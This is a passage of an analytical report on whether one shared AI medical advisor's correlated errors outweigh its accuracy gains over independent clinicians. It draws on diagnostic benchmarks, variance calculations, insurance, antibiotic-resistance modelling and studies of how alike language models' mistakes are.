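Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one algorithm could contain everything the separate judges know. It could at least simulate all of them and reproduce their decisions exactly. It could also improve on those decisions as an *ensemble*, an algorithm that combines several others, because it could use every firm's estimate in every decision, whereas firms judging separately each use only their own.

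The simulations used 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the firms' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5. An ensemble that averaged all the estimates did best at choosing candidates, whatever the number of firms. Separate firms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

Building such an ensemble may not be practical. To preserve the variety of human hiring managers, a developer would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automation. If one firm relies on a personality test and another on social media, a central developer may decide that collecting both is not worth the cost. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a competitor could profit by using whatever information the shared algorithm ignores, but they leave open whether ensembles are feasible.

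A service could combine AI advisors by sending each medical question to models from several companies, which seems easier than combining human ones. The benefit would depend on whether the models make different mistakes. The commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied often failed on the same cases, and averaging their answers would not have corrected those shared errors.

### Options that nobody tries

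Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling objection to be that a shared advisor may stop learning too soon, which earlier critics had barely mentioned. Suppose two drugs treat the same condition, and the better one happens to work badly in its first few patients. An advisor that always recommends whatever has worked best so far will stop recommending the better drug and may never discover its mistake. If several advisors each learn only from their own patients, they are less likely to all give up on the better drug.

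Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, a single advisor of this kind is more likely than several separate ones to leave society mistaken about which option is better. The single advisor sees everyone's results, but this does not solve the problem, because its recommendations determine which results exist.

Several things weaken the objection in practice. Large online platforms deliberately show some users options that look second-best, to test whether they are better than they seem. People who have unusual preferences or ignore the advice also try other options. Firms cannot all hire the same person, so some have to try less promising candidates. Even so, in a simulation of 200 hiring rounds with 100 candidates, separate firms did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. An ensemble that began with all the firms' information made better hires than either.

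Scarcity does not force this kind of exploration in medicine, since millions of patients can take the same drug. Medicine therefore fits the theorem better than hiring does, and Hedden and Raghavan say that where the theorem fits, it is a strong reason to prefer separate algorithms. Clinical trials provide some protection, because researchers assign treatments to learn which works better. But many everyday decisions are never tested in a trial, such as how long to wait before scanning a patient with a particular kind of back pain. If every patient received the same advice on such a decision, doctors would have little chance to learn whether different advice was better.

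### How large the accuracy gap is

None of these arguments shows that a shared advisor is more accurate than the people it would replace. Some evidence on that question comes from a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), published in *Science* in October 2026 and described in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

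Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The physician or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as a gatekeeper and reveals findings only when asked. If the real patient never had a requested test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. The researchers kept the 56 most recent cases out of the system's development to guard against memorised answers.

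A gap this large is a strong argument for a shared advisor. If physicians' errors were independent, every case were equally hard, and a patient could always recognise the right diagnosis when she heard it, she would still have to see four physicians, all with reference materials, to have an 83% chance of hearing it (1 − 0.64⁴ = 0.83). At the study's error rates, the system would misdiagnose about 170 of 1,000 patients, compared with about 640 for physicians working alone. Even if the 170 all had the same few diseases, there would be about 470 fewer mistakes.

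MAI-DxO imitates a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the work. In the version that Nori and colleagues describe, a single language model plays all five. Arguing against the leading theory may expose a hasty conclusion, but it will not reveal a disease that the model never learned to recognise. Such a panel lacks the separate sources of information that make Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble so accurate.

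The simulation also leaves out much of what happens in a consultation. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, but real patients forget things and play down their symptoms. The complex cases all come from a journal's diagnostic puzzle series, so they are little help in estimating how often the system would find disease in healthy people. The diagnostician can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, but cannot refer the patient, so a generalist who would sensibly have sent a puzzling patient to a specialist has to guess. As Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, the doctors were also not specialists working together on hard cases.

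Naming the disease also does not establish how urgently a patient needs care, as ChatGPT Health's advice in the asthma case showed. EconoTimes notes that the MAI-DxO study did not establish whether patients would be healthier. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians, but has not given a start date.

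Other research suggests that the accuracy gap extends beyond simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers an April study in *Science* that included real patient cases from Beth Israel's emergency department. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on the study's tests of diagnosis and care decisions.

The gap can also disappear when the doctors are experts in the problem. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a study in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. A patient who would have seen one of those experts would get less accurate advice from the model, even before we account for shared errors.

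## When individual errors cancel out, and for whom

If each of N consultations goes wrong with probability p, the expected number of errors is Np, whatever the error correlation ρ. What correlation does change is how far the actual number is likely to be from the expected one. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

This follows from counting each consultation as 1 if the advice is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each count has a variance of p(1 − p), so N independent counts have a total variance of Np(1 − p). If the counts are correlated, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of consultations adds ρp(1 − p). The number of pairs grows with the square of N, so even a small correlation can account for most of the total variance at the scale of a popular chatbot.

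### A million consultations

Suppose a million people ask about the same type of case, and each has a 5% chance of getting wrong advice. The expected number of errors is 50,000. If clinicians answer and their errors are independent, the standard deviation is √47,500, or about 218, so the total will almost certainly be between 49,000 and 51,000.

Now suppose one model answers everyone by the same rule, and before anyone has checked the rule, we think there is a 5% chance that it is wrong. The model makes either no errors or a million. The expected number is still 50,000, but the standard deviation is about 218,000, a thousand times the clinicians'.

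A real advisor handles many case types. If the million people are split equally among 1,000 case types, and the model has an independent 5% chance of applying the wrong rule to each type, it will probably be wrong about roughly 50 types. The standard deviation of the total number of people given wrong advice falls to about 6,900.

| Who answers | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Who gets wrong advice |
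|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clinicians | 50,000 | 218 | About one patient in 20, at random |
| One model, one case type | 50,000 | 218,000 | Everyone or no one |
| One model, 1,000 case types | 50,000 | 6,900 | Everyone in about 50 case types |

Someone who sees only the annual total of errors might not notice anything unusual about the model with 1,000 case types. The total would usually be between about 37,000 and 63,000, and ordinary changes in who falls ill could explain a swing of that size. Yet everyone in about 50 groups of a thousand patients would have received wrong advice. Smaller groups are even harder to detect from the total. With 100,000 case types of ten people each, the standard deviation of the total is only about 690, although the model gives wrong advice to everyone in about 5,000 groups.

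An average correlation can hide this too. With 1,000 case types, two consultations picked at random have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to the same type, so the average correlation across all pairs is only about 0.001, even though it is 1 within each type. To find shared errors, an auditor therefore has to compare similar cases.

In practice, case types differ in size. If one type makes up 100,000 of the million consultations and 900 others have 1,000 each, the standard deviation rises to about 22,800, and the one common complaint accounts for nearly all of it. Developers have good reason to test their advice on common complaints first, since a wrong rule there does the most damage.

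The clinicians' figure of 218 also depends on their errors being exactly independent. If a shared guideline gave those errors a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation for a million patients of one case type would be about 21,800. That is 100 times as large, though still only a tenth of the model's. Adding more clinicians would not help much, because the variance of the *error rate* (errors divided by consultations) is

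p(1 − p)[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The term containing N shrinks as the number of consultations grows, but the other term, ρp(1 − p), stays the same. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call this remainder a floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each model's decisions that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Averaging this part over any number of such models could remove only about half of its variance in a single model.

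### Who gains from cancellation

A steady total does not help a patient who sees one doctor once. Her chance of wrong advice is 5% whether her doctor's errors are independent of other doctors' errors or identical to them. If her advice is wrong, the good advice another patient receives does not make up for it.

She may still think it fairer for errors to fall at random. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants have unequal claims, because some are better qualified. That reply does not work for two patients with equally severe asthma. But good advice, unlike a job, can go to everyone who needs it, so Broome's principle supports leaving errors to chance only while no advisor can get every case type right.

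Whether errors are correlated matters more to someone who asks about the same problem repeatedly. Suppose she asks three times, with a 5% chance of a wrong answer each time. If she has a severe allergy and one wrong answer during a reaction could kill her, she is safer with a perfectly consistent advisor than with three independent clinicians. The chance of getting at least one wrong answer is 5% with the advisor and about 14% with the clinicians. But if she has a changing mole and one right answer would be enough to get it removed in time, she is much safer with the clinicians. The chance that all three miss it is 1 in 8,000, while the chance that the advisor misses it every time is 1 in 20.

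A second opinion helps for the same reason as the extra visits about the mole. Rearranging the definition of ρ gives the chance that two advisors are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two advisors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, both are wrong about 7% of the time, and a patient whose first opinion was wrong has a 71% chance of hearing a wrong second opinion, rather than 10%. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of roughly 0.68 between copies of the same language model.

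If k independent advisors are each wrong with probability p, the chance that all of them are wrong is pᵏ, but getting independent advisors may require more than building several models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* distinguishes two reasons why every model trained on one dataset might fail the same person. Sometimes the failures come from randomness in training, and another model trained on the same data may get her case right. At other times the dataset contains nobody like her, and more models trained on it will not help, even though all of them could be very accurate overall. If her group makes up one in 10,000 people, a random sample of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of including no one from it, and getting that chance down to 1% takes about 46,000 records.

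When someone averages several opinions, a useful measure is the *effective number of opinions*:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

This is the number of independent opinions whose average would vary as much as the average of the N correlated ones. At a correlation of 0.68, two opinions are worth 1.19 independent ones and ten are worth 1.4. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.5, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows. If the correlation were 0.40, ten opinions would be worth about 2.2 independent ones.

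Begin and colleagues tested this in simulated prediction markets, where copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. One copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. Markets with between 5 and 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, so adding copies did not improve accuracy. The copies tended to be right or wrong together. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be on other subjects. The formula also applies only roughly to these markets, because it describes a simple average, while copies that had won more money could place larger bets.

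Insurers and health systems gain most directly from cancellation because they pay for the total. Suppose each wrong answer in the million consultations costs a malpractice insurer $1,000. The expected bill is $50 million. If independent clinicians give the advice, a reserve of $51 million will almost always cover it. If one model applies one rule to everyone, the insurer faces a one in 20 chance of a $1 billion bill.

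Insurers worry about losses of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more correlated claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, compares the failure of a widely used model to terrorism or a pandemic, because thousands of unrelated customers could claim at once. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from upcoming policies in 2026. Correlated losses are only one of their reasons, and CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or how the customers control those models.

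Through insurance, a patient who sees one doctor once also benefits indirectly when errors cancel out. An insurer can plan for a steady total of 50,000 mistakes and compensate her if her doctor makes one of them, but if a million people suffer the same mistake together, the insurer may have excluded that risk or may run out of money.

### When the spread itself does harm

If each error does the same harm however many others occur, the expected harm depends only on the expected number of errors. A 5% chance of a million errors is then as bad, on average, as 50,000 errors for certain. If total harm grows faster than the number of errors, variation in that number adds to the expected harm. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of errors. For a million consultations of one case type, the expected harm from the single model is then 20 times that from the independent clinicians, although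 both have the same expected number of errors.

The work of correcting errors can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. Writing a correction takes about as much work for ten patients as for ten thousand, so one error repeated across many patients may take less work to correct than the same number of different errors. In that case, the spread in the number of errors lowers the expected amount of work.

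When clients mistakenly sell the same investment, their combined loss grows faster than the number of sellers. If the price falls in proportion to the amount sold, doubling the number of sellers doubles the fall and applies it to twice as many shares, so the combined loss is four times as large. Independent bad advice does much less damage, because one client's mistaken purchase often offsets another's mistaken sale. The clients themselves gain from this cancellation, even if each takes advice only once.

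*Destabilizing Financial Advice* (Da, Larrain and colleagues, 2018) examines a case in which many clients acted on the same advice. From 2011, a Chilean firm called Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") charged pension savers about $20 a year and told them by email when to switch between stock and bond funds. Its recommendations mostly followed short-term trends. The working-paper version, *Coordinated Noise Trading* (2016), estimates that the resulting switches moved $1 billion to $5 billion, or 10% to 20% of the funds' assets. Share prices moved by about 1% on the first day after a recommendation and returned to normal after a couple of weeks.

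The pension system's rules set the price for a switch two days after a saver requested it, so followers who reacted at once traded at a price that other followers had probably already pushed against them. Part of what they lost went to whoever took the other side of the trade, so the loss to society was smaller than theirs. But the pension funds replaced some hard-to-sell investments with cash to prepare for the next wave of switches. This probably lowered long-term returns for savers who had never heard of the firm.

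Shared behaviour can also steady a market. Ross and colleagues simulated trading between language models and participants who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, replacing more of the random traders with models brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, in which they falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and instructed the models to trade on the lower estimate. With only models trading, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Because of that instruction, the experiment partly tested whether the models would do as they were told, and it had no human investors for comparison. Still, it shows that models acting alike can help or harm a market, depending on whether their information is right.

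In medicine, uniform advice can do harm even when it is right for each patient. If doctors give everyone with an infection the same antibiotic, bacteria that resist it survive treatment in every patient and spread. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* explains that two early models therefore favoured giving different patients different drugs over giving everyone the same drug and switching it periodically.

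In *Comparing Strategies to Introduce Two New Antibiotics for Gonorrhea*, Kline, Oliveira Roster and colleagues (2025) simulated two ways of prescribing three drugs to men who have sex with men in the United States. Under one strategy, every patient received the same drug until 5% of infections were resistant to it, and then everyone moved to the next. Under the other, each patient received one of the three drugs at random. Within ten years, resistance to the first drug reached 5% in 99.6% of simulations of the one-drug-at-a-time strategy, while no drug reached that level in any simulation of the random split. After 30 years, the one-drug-at-a-time strategy had used up an average of 1.83 of the three drugs, compared with 0.25 for the random split.

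The evidence from real hospitals is weaker. *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing* (Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that trials covering nearly 4 million patient-days were too variable to show that either mixing drugs or rotating them works. *Correlation between Antimicrobial Resistance and the Hospital-Wide Diverse Use of Broad-Spectrum Antibiotics* reports that in Japanese hospital data from 2015 to 2022, more varied antibiotic use was associated with lower resistance in two kinds of bacteria, while total use did not correlate with resistance. Something other than varied use may explain the association.

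A uniform rule can even be the best policy. *Local Prevalence of Ceftriaxone Resistance Informs Optimal Deployment of New Gonorrhea Treatments* (Oliveira Roster, Rönn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of introducing a new drug alongside ceftriaxone, the standard treatment. Giving everyone both drugs did best where resistance to ceftriaxone was rare, while splitting patients equally between the two drugs was among the better strategies where resistance was already common. A single AI advisor could follow either policy, since it could assign drugs at random as easily as recommend the same ones to everyone. The danger is an advisor that recommends whichever drug looks best for each patient separately and so ends up recommending the same one to them all.

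Antibiotic use may also have a threshold beyond which resistance rises sharply. *Identifying Targets for Antibiotic Use for the Management of Carbapenem-Resistant Acinetobacter baumannii* estimated such thresholds for several types of antibiotic at six hospital sites in Oman and found that they differed between sites. Independent errors protect against crossing a threshold only if the usual total is below it. Suppose resistance rises sharply once unnecessary prescriptions reach 60,000 a year. Independent clinicians who write about 50,000 will almost never reach that number, while a single model with a 5% chance of writing a million will reach it one time in 20. If the threshold is 40,000 instead, the clinicians cross it every year, while the model still crosses it only one time in 20.

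Some people would choose a smaller spread even when harms simply add up. The economist Charles Manski argues that it is unwise for guidelines to recommend the same treatment for all similar patients when nobody knows which treatment is best. In *The value of variation in clinical practice under uncertainty* (2014), he considers a planner who wants to minimize the largest possible loss from a wrong choice. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients, and a newer one cures either 50% or 80%. Giving the newer treatment to all of 1,000 patients could lose 100 cures, and giving everyone the older one could lose 200. If two-thirds get the newer treatment, the loss is about 67 cures whether its cure rate is 50% or 80%.

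A planner who only wanted the most cures on average, and thought 50% and 80% equally likely, would give everyone the newer treatment. Manski's argument therefore depends on accepting a slightly worse average to avoid the worst outcomes. Manski also recommends deliberate variation, in proportions that reflect the evidence, and the existing variation among doctors might be far from those proportions.

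### How much more accurate a shared advisor must be

When total harm is proportional to the number of errors, a shared advisor is better on average if it makes fewer errors than the clinicians it replaces. When harm grows faster than the number of errors, the advisor has to be more accurate than the clinicians by a margin that depends on how steeply harm grows.

Suppose each error does one unit of direct harm, and all the errors together do extra harm that grows with the square of their number. K errors then do K + K²/M units of harm in total, where M is the number of errors at which the extra harm equals the direct harm. For a million consultations, the table gives the error rate at which a shared model's expected harm would equal that of independent clinicians who are wrong 5% of the time.

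| Case types with separate rules | Extra cost | Highest acceptable error rate for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | None | 5% |
| 1 | Equals direct cost at 1,000,000 errors | 2.6% |
| 1 | Equals direct cost at 100,000 errors | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | Depends on the overall total; equals direct cost at 100,000 errors | 4.98% |
| 1,000 | Arises separately in each case type; equals direct cost at 100 errors in that type | 0.7% |

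In the most demanding rows, the model has to make about one-seventh as many errors as the clinicians. But with 1,000 case types and harm that depends only on the overall total, it barely has to be more accurate than they are, because its errors about different types largely cancel out. Extra burden on a single service that treats everyone, such as an emergency department, would be this kind of harm. If each case type has its own drug, and overusing that drug breeds resistance to it, errors about other case types do not offset the harm.

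The requirement is easier to meet where clinicians are often wrong. If total harm grew with the square of the number of errors, the highest acceptable error rate for a model with one rule would be the square of the clinicians' rate. That limit would be 0.25% if clinicians were wrong 5% of the time, but 41% if they were wrong 64% of the time, as physicians with reference materials were in the MAI-DxO study. MAI-DxO was wrong 17% of the time, so it would be the better choice even on this strict assumption.

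Replacing a shared model with independent humans is not the only alternative, because people can also divide cases among several models. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* works out when it is worth giving some farms a less accurate model. Let r₁ and r₂ be the average squared errors of the better and the worse model, and let λ be the weight of the cost that depends on all the farms' combined error, relative to the cost of each farm's own error. If there are many farms and the two models' shared errors are unrelated, moving a few farms to the worse model reduces the total cost when

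λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁).

For example, if the worse model's squared error is 20% larger and ρ is 0.25, the move is worthwhile when λ is above 0.4. With the same ρ, the critical value of λ for five Moroccan cereal systems ranged from 0.35 to 2.34. The paper then set λ at 20 and divided the farms among three models, allowing the average squared error to rise by at most 10%. This lowered the modelled cost by 11% to 42%. When the models' shared errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the reduction was 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 it practically disappeared. The values of ρ and λ were assumptions, so these results illustrate the trade-off but don't estimate what a real farming region would gain.

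The table's strictest requirement also assumes that clinicians err independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, their expected costs would be higher, and the highest acceptable error rate for a model with one rule would rise from 0.7% to 1.1%.

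## How independent clinicians' errors are, and how shared an AI model's are

The calculations so far have mostly compared clinicians whose errors are independent with a model that gives the same answer to everyone with the same type of problem. Sceptics say that neither exists. Two doctors who have never met may have learned from the same textbook and may find the same symptoms misleading, so a patient who switches between them may get the same wrong answer twice. A model may give two men with chest pain different advice, sending one to hospital and not the other, either by chance or because they worded their questions differently. If doctors repeat each other's mistakes and a model's answers vary, replacing doctors with a model may raise the error correlation much less than both sides assume.

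### When people who work separately make the same mistake

For decades, textbooks warned doctors not to give beta-blockers to patients with heart failure. These drugs make the heart beat more slowly and less forcefully, which seemed dangerous when it was already too weak. Most doctors followed the warning, so a patient who saw five of them in 1985 would probably have heard the same wrong advice from all five. In 1999, the CIBIS-II trial reported on 2,647 patients who took either the beta-blocker bisoprolol or a placebo. Over a little more than a year, 11.8% of those on bisoprolol died, compared with 17.3% of those on the placebo. Beta-blockers are now a standard treatment for the kind of heart failure in the trial.

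Not all doctors agreed, however. A few cardiologists in Gothenburg, Sweden, had been giving beta-blockers to such patients since the 1970s, and their encouraging results helped prompt the later trials.

People can also repeat each other's mistakes without sharing a faulty textbook. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested a method for making critical software safer. Several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method works best if a mistake in one version rarely appears in the others.

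Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification but could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million new tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

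In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more of the students' programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to the software blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment and did not think it was to blame. Some parts of the problem may have been harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

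Joint failures were ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently, but the programs were still far from behaving like copies of one advisor. The published counts imply that when one program failed a test, another program picked at random failed the same test 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%, but the other program was still right 98% of the time. The error correlation, ρ, is only about 0.02. When errors are rare, a second opinion can catch nearly all of them even if they coincide much more often than they would by chance.

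Doctors make far more mistakes than these programs did, and some of their cases are much harder than others, so doctors' errors may be more strongly correlated than the programs' were. The experiment shows that people who work separately can make the same mistakes, but its figures do not carry over to medicine.

### How much one model's answers vary

The sceptics' other claim, that a model does not always give the same answer to the same question, is well supported by recent tests. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports sending identical requests several times to 14 commercial deployments of language models, asking whether documents about medical devices met various requirements. No deployment always returned the same output for the same request, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict. Two runs gave opposite verdicts on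 whether a study of glucose meters met a requirement to include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level, and three others gave the answer that this could not be determined.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system based on a language model reviewed each patient's medication ten times. The reviews were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%). A second model graded the reviews. Its grades for the same review varied only about a fifth as much as its grades across different reviews, so most of the variation came from the reviews themselves.

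Models seem much steadier when they choose between two clear options. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. They gave each dilemma ten times to each of 12 models and once to each of 25 physicians. The typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas. The physicians often disagreed with one another, and on 24 dilemmas neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The models were just as consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians as on the others.

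None of the options in these dilemmas was wrong, so the study measured differences in values, not errors. It also found that models differed in how they weighed a patient's wishes against the risk of harm. A patient who consults several models about such a choice may therefore hear several defensible views, but asking the same model again will usually give the same view.

Physicians also varied more than models in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), in which both rated preventive measures for two patients. The standard deviation of the physicians' ratings was about two to two and a half times that of the models, depending on the patient and the length of the visit.

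Even a model that often gives inconsistent answers can have highly correlated errors. ChatGPT Health sent the suffocating woman in the Mount Sinai evaluation to a future appointment in 84% of attempts and gave her better advice in the other 16%. Suppose a model is wrong 84% of the time on one case type in ten and 2% of the time on the rest, which makes it wrong about 10% of the time overall. The correlation between its errors for two patients with the same type of case is then 0.66. A patient with one of the difficult case types who asks three times has a 59% chance of getting three wrong answers. If each answer instead had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, that chance would be about 0.1%.

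How correlated a model's errors are depends on how unevenly its mistakes are spread across case types. Its errors would be independent only if it were equally likely to err on every type. Random variation from run to run reduces the correlation, but it also weakens the case for a consistent advisor, because similar patients no longer get the same advice. A model can be both biased on certain case types and inconsistent from run to run.

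Rewording a question may not help much either. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 200 medical exam questions, using five styles of prompt. One model, Gemma 2, chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 questions (38.5%). A model guessing at random among four options would do this on 0.3% of questions. Gemma 2 is much weaker than the models most people now use, so the 38.5% doesn't show how often those models err. But the result shows that getting the same answer to five versions of a question is poor evidence that the answer is right.

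### How often doctors and models miss the same diagnosis

Researchers can compare human errors with a model's by giving both the same cases and measuring the *double-fault rate*, the share of cases that two advisors both get wrong. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) had the data to do this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 physicians' diagnoses from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They then asked five language models, all since superseded, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

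Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models missed it in 34% to 54%. When a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, compared with 51% across all cases. A physician could therefore often correct a model, but the two tended to miss the same cases.

When two advisors have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, and are both wrong with probability P, the error correlation is

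ρ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies this to the published percentages for the most and least accurate of the five models.

| Model compared with one physician | Model misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 34% | 17% | 24% | about 0.3 |
| Least accurate | 54% | 26% | 34% | about 0.3 |

A correlation of 0.3 between a doctor's errors and a model's is substantial. It probably arises mostly because some cases are hard for anyone, and perhaps because some case descriptions leave out something important. The physicians' miss rate is also somewhat inflated, because they could list any number of diagnoses, even just one, while the models always gave five, and because more than half of the physicians were still in specialist training.

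Two advisors who are both wrong may still disagree. If a doctor suspects gallstones and a model suggests an ulcer, the patient knows the diagnosis is uncertain and may ask for more tests. If both say gallstones, the second opinion makes the wrong diagnosis look more certain. Zöller and colleagues found that when both advisors were wrong, two models were more likely than a physician and a model to put the same wrong diagnosis first. This gap in agreement was larger for wrong answers than for all answers together.

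The comparison of wrong answers did not include pairs of physicians, which would have been the best test of how independent their errors are. The results for groups provide indirect evidence. When Zöller and colleagues combined the lists of five physicians into one, the correct diagnosis was missing from the top five in 22% of cases. If each physician had a 49% chance of missing any case, independently of the others, all five would miss it only 3% of the time. Part of the gap arises because a diagnosis that only one physician names can drop out of the combined list. The rest suggests that physicians, too, tend to miss the same cases.

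A smaller study better shows how strong this tendency can be. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave written descriptions of 40 rare diseases to 42 orthopaedic physicians in China, who could not look anything up. The 27 physicians of intermediate rank were right 42% of the time on average, and the 15 senior physicians 59% of the time.

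If all 40 cases had been equally hard for the 27 intermediate physicians and their errors had been independent, the chance that at least two-thirds of them would get a given case right would have been about 1%. This would probably not have happened in any of the 40 cases, but it happened in 14. Li and colleagues did not report how often two physicians missed the same case, but their counts imply an error correlation of at least 0.11 between two of these 27. The true correlation is probably higher, because 0.11 assumes that the physicians were as evenly split on each case as the counts allow.

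Li and colleagues' statistical model also suggests that physicians tended to miss the same cases. In the model, the case explained far more of the variation in correct answers than the physician did, although Li and colleagues warn that the estimates are so large that the model may be unstable. The physicians were also likely to share gaps in knowledge, because few orthopaedic physicians see these diseases and none could consult a reference book. Errors on common complaints might be less correlated. The two dermatologists whose judgements Toups and colleagues analysed, the only other clinicians compared directly so far in this report, also made more joint errors than would be expected if their errors were independent.

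On the rare diseases, the physicians shared more blind spots with each other than with the AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models in the study, was right in 36 of the 40 cases. Most physicians in both groups were wrong in 13 of those 36 cases and in all four that Claude missed, so replacing the majority's answer with the model's would not have introduced a new error in any case. Four misses are very few, and Claude may have seen descriptions of these diseases in training. Still, patients can avoid a mistake that many doctors share by consulting a model, just as they can avoid a model's mistake by consulting a doctor.

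### How alike different models' mistakes are

Asking a second model would be an easy way to avoid the first one's mistakes if the two usually made different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

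One leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The other leaderboard covered 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong there, their answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

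Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On the first leaderboard, their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies match about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

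Users cannot always tell from the brand which models are alike. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. They compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent and equally accurate:

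κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure, κ, is 0 if the models agree only as often as independent ones would, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models with similar probabilities but different top answers do not count as completely different.

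Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now old. If the trend has continued, today's leading models may make even more similar mistakes, but only a new measurement could confirm that.

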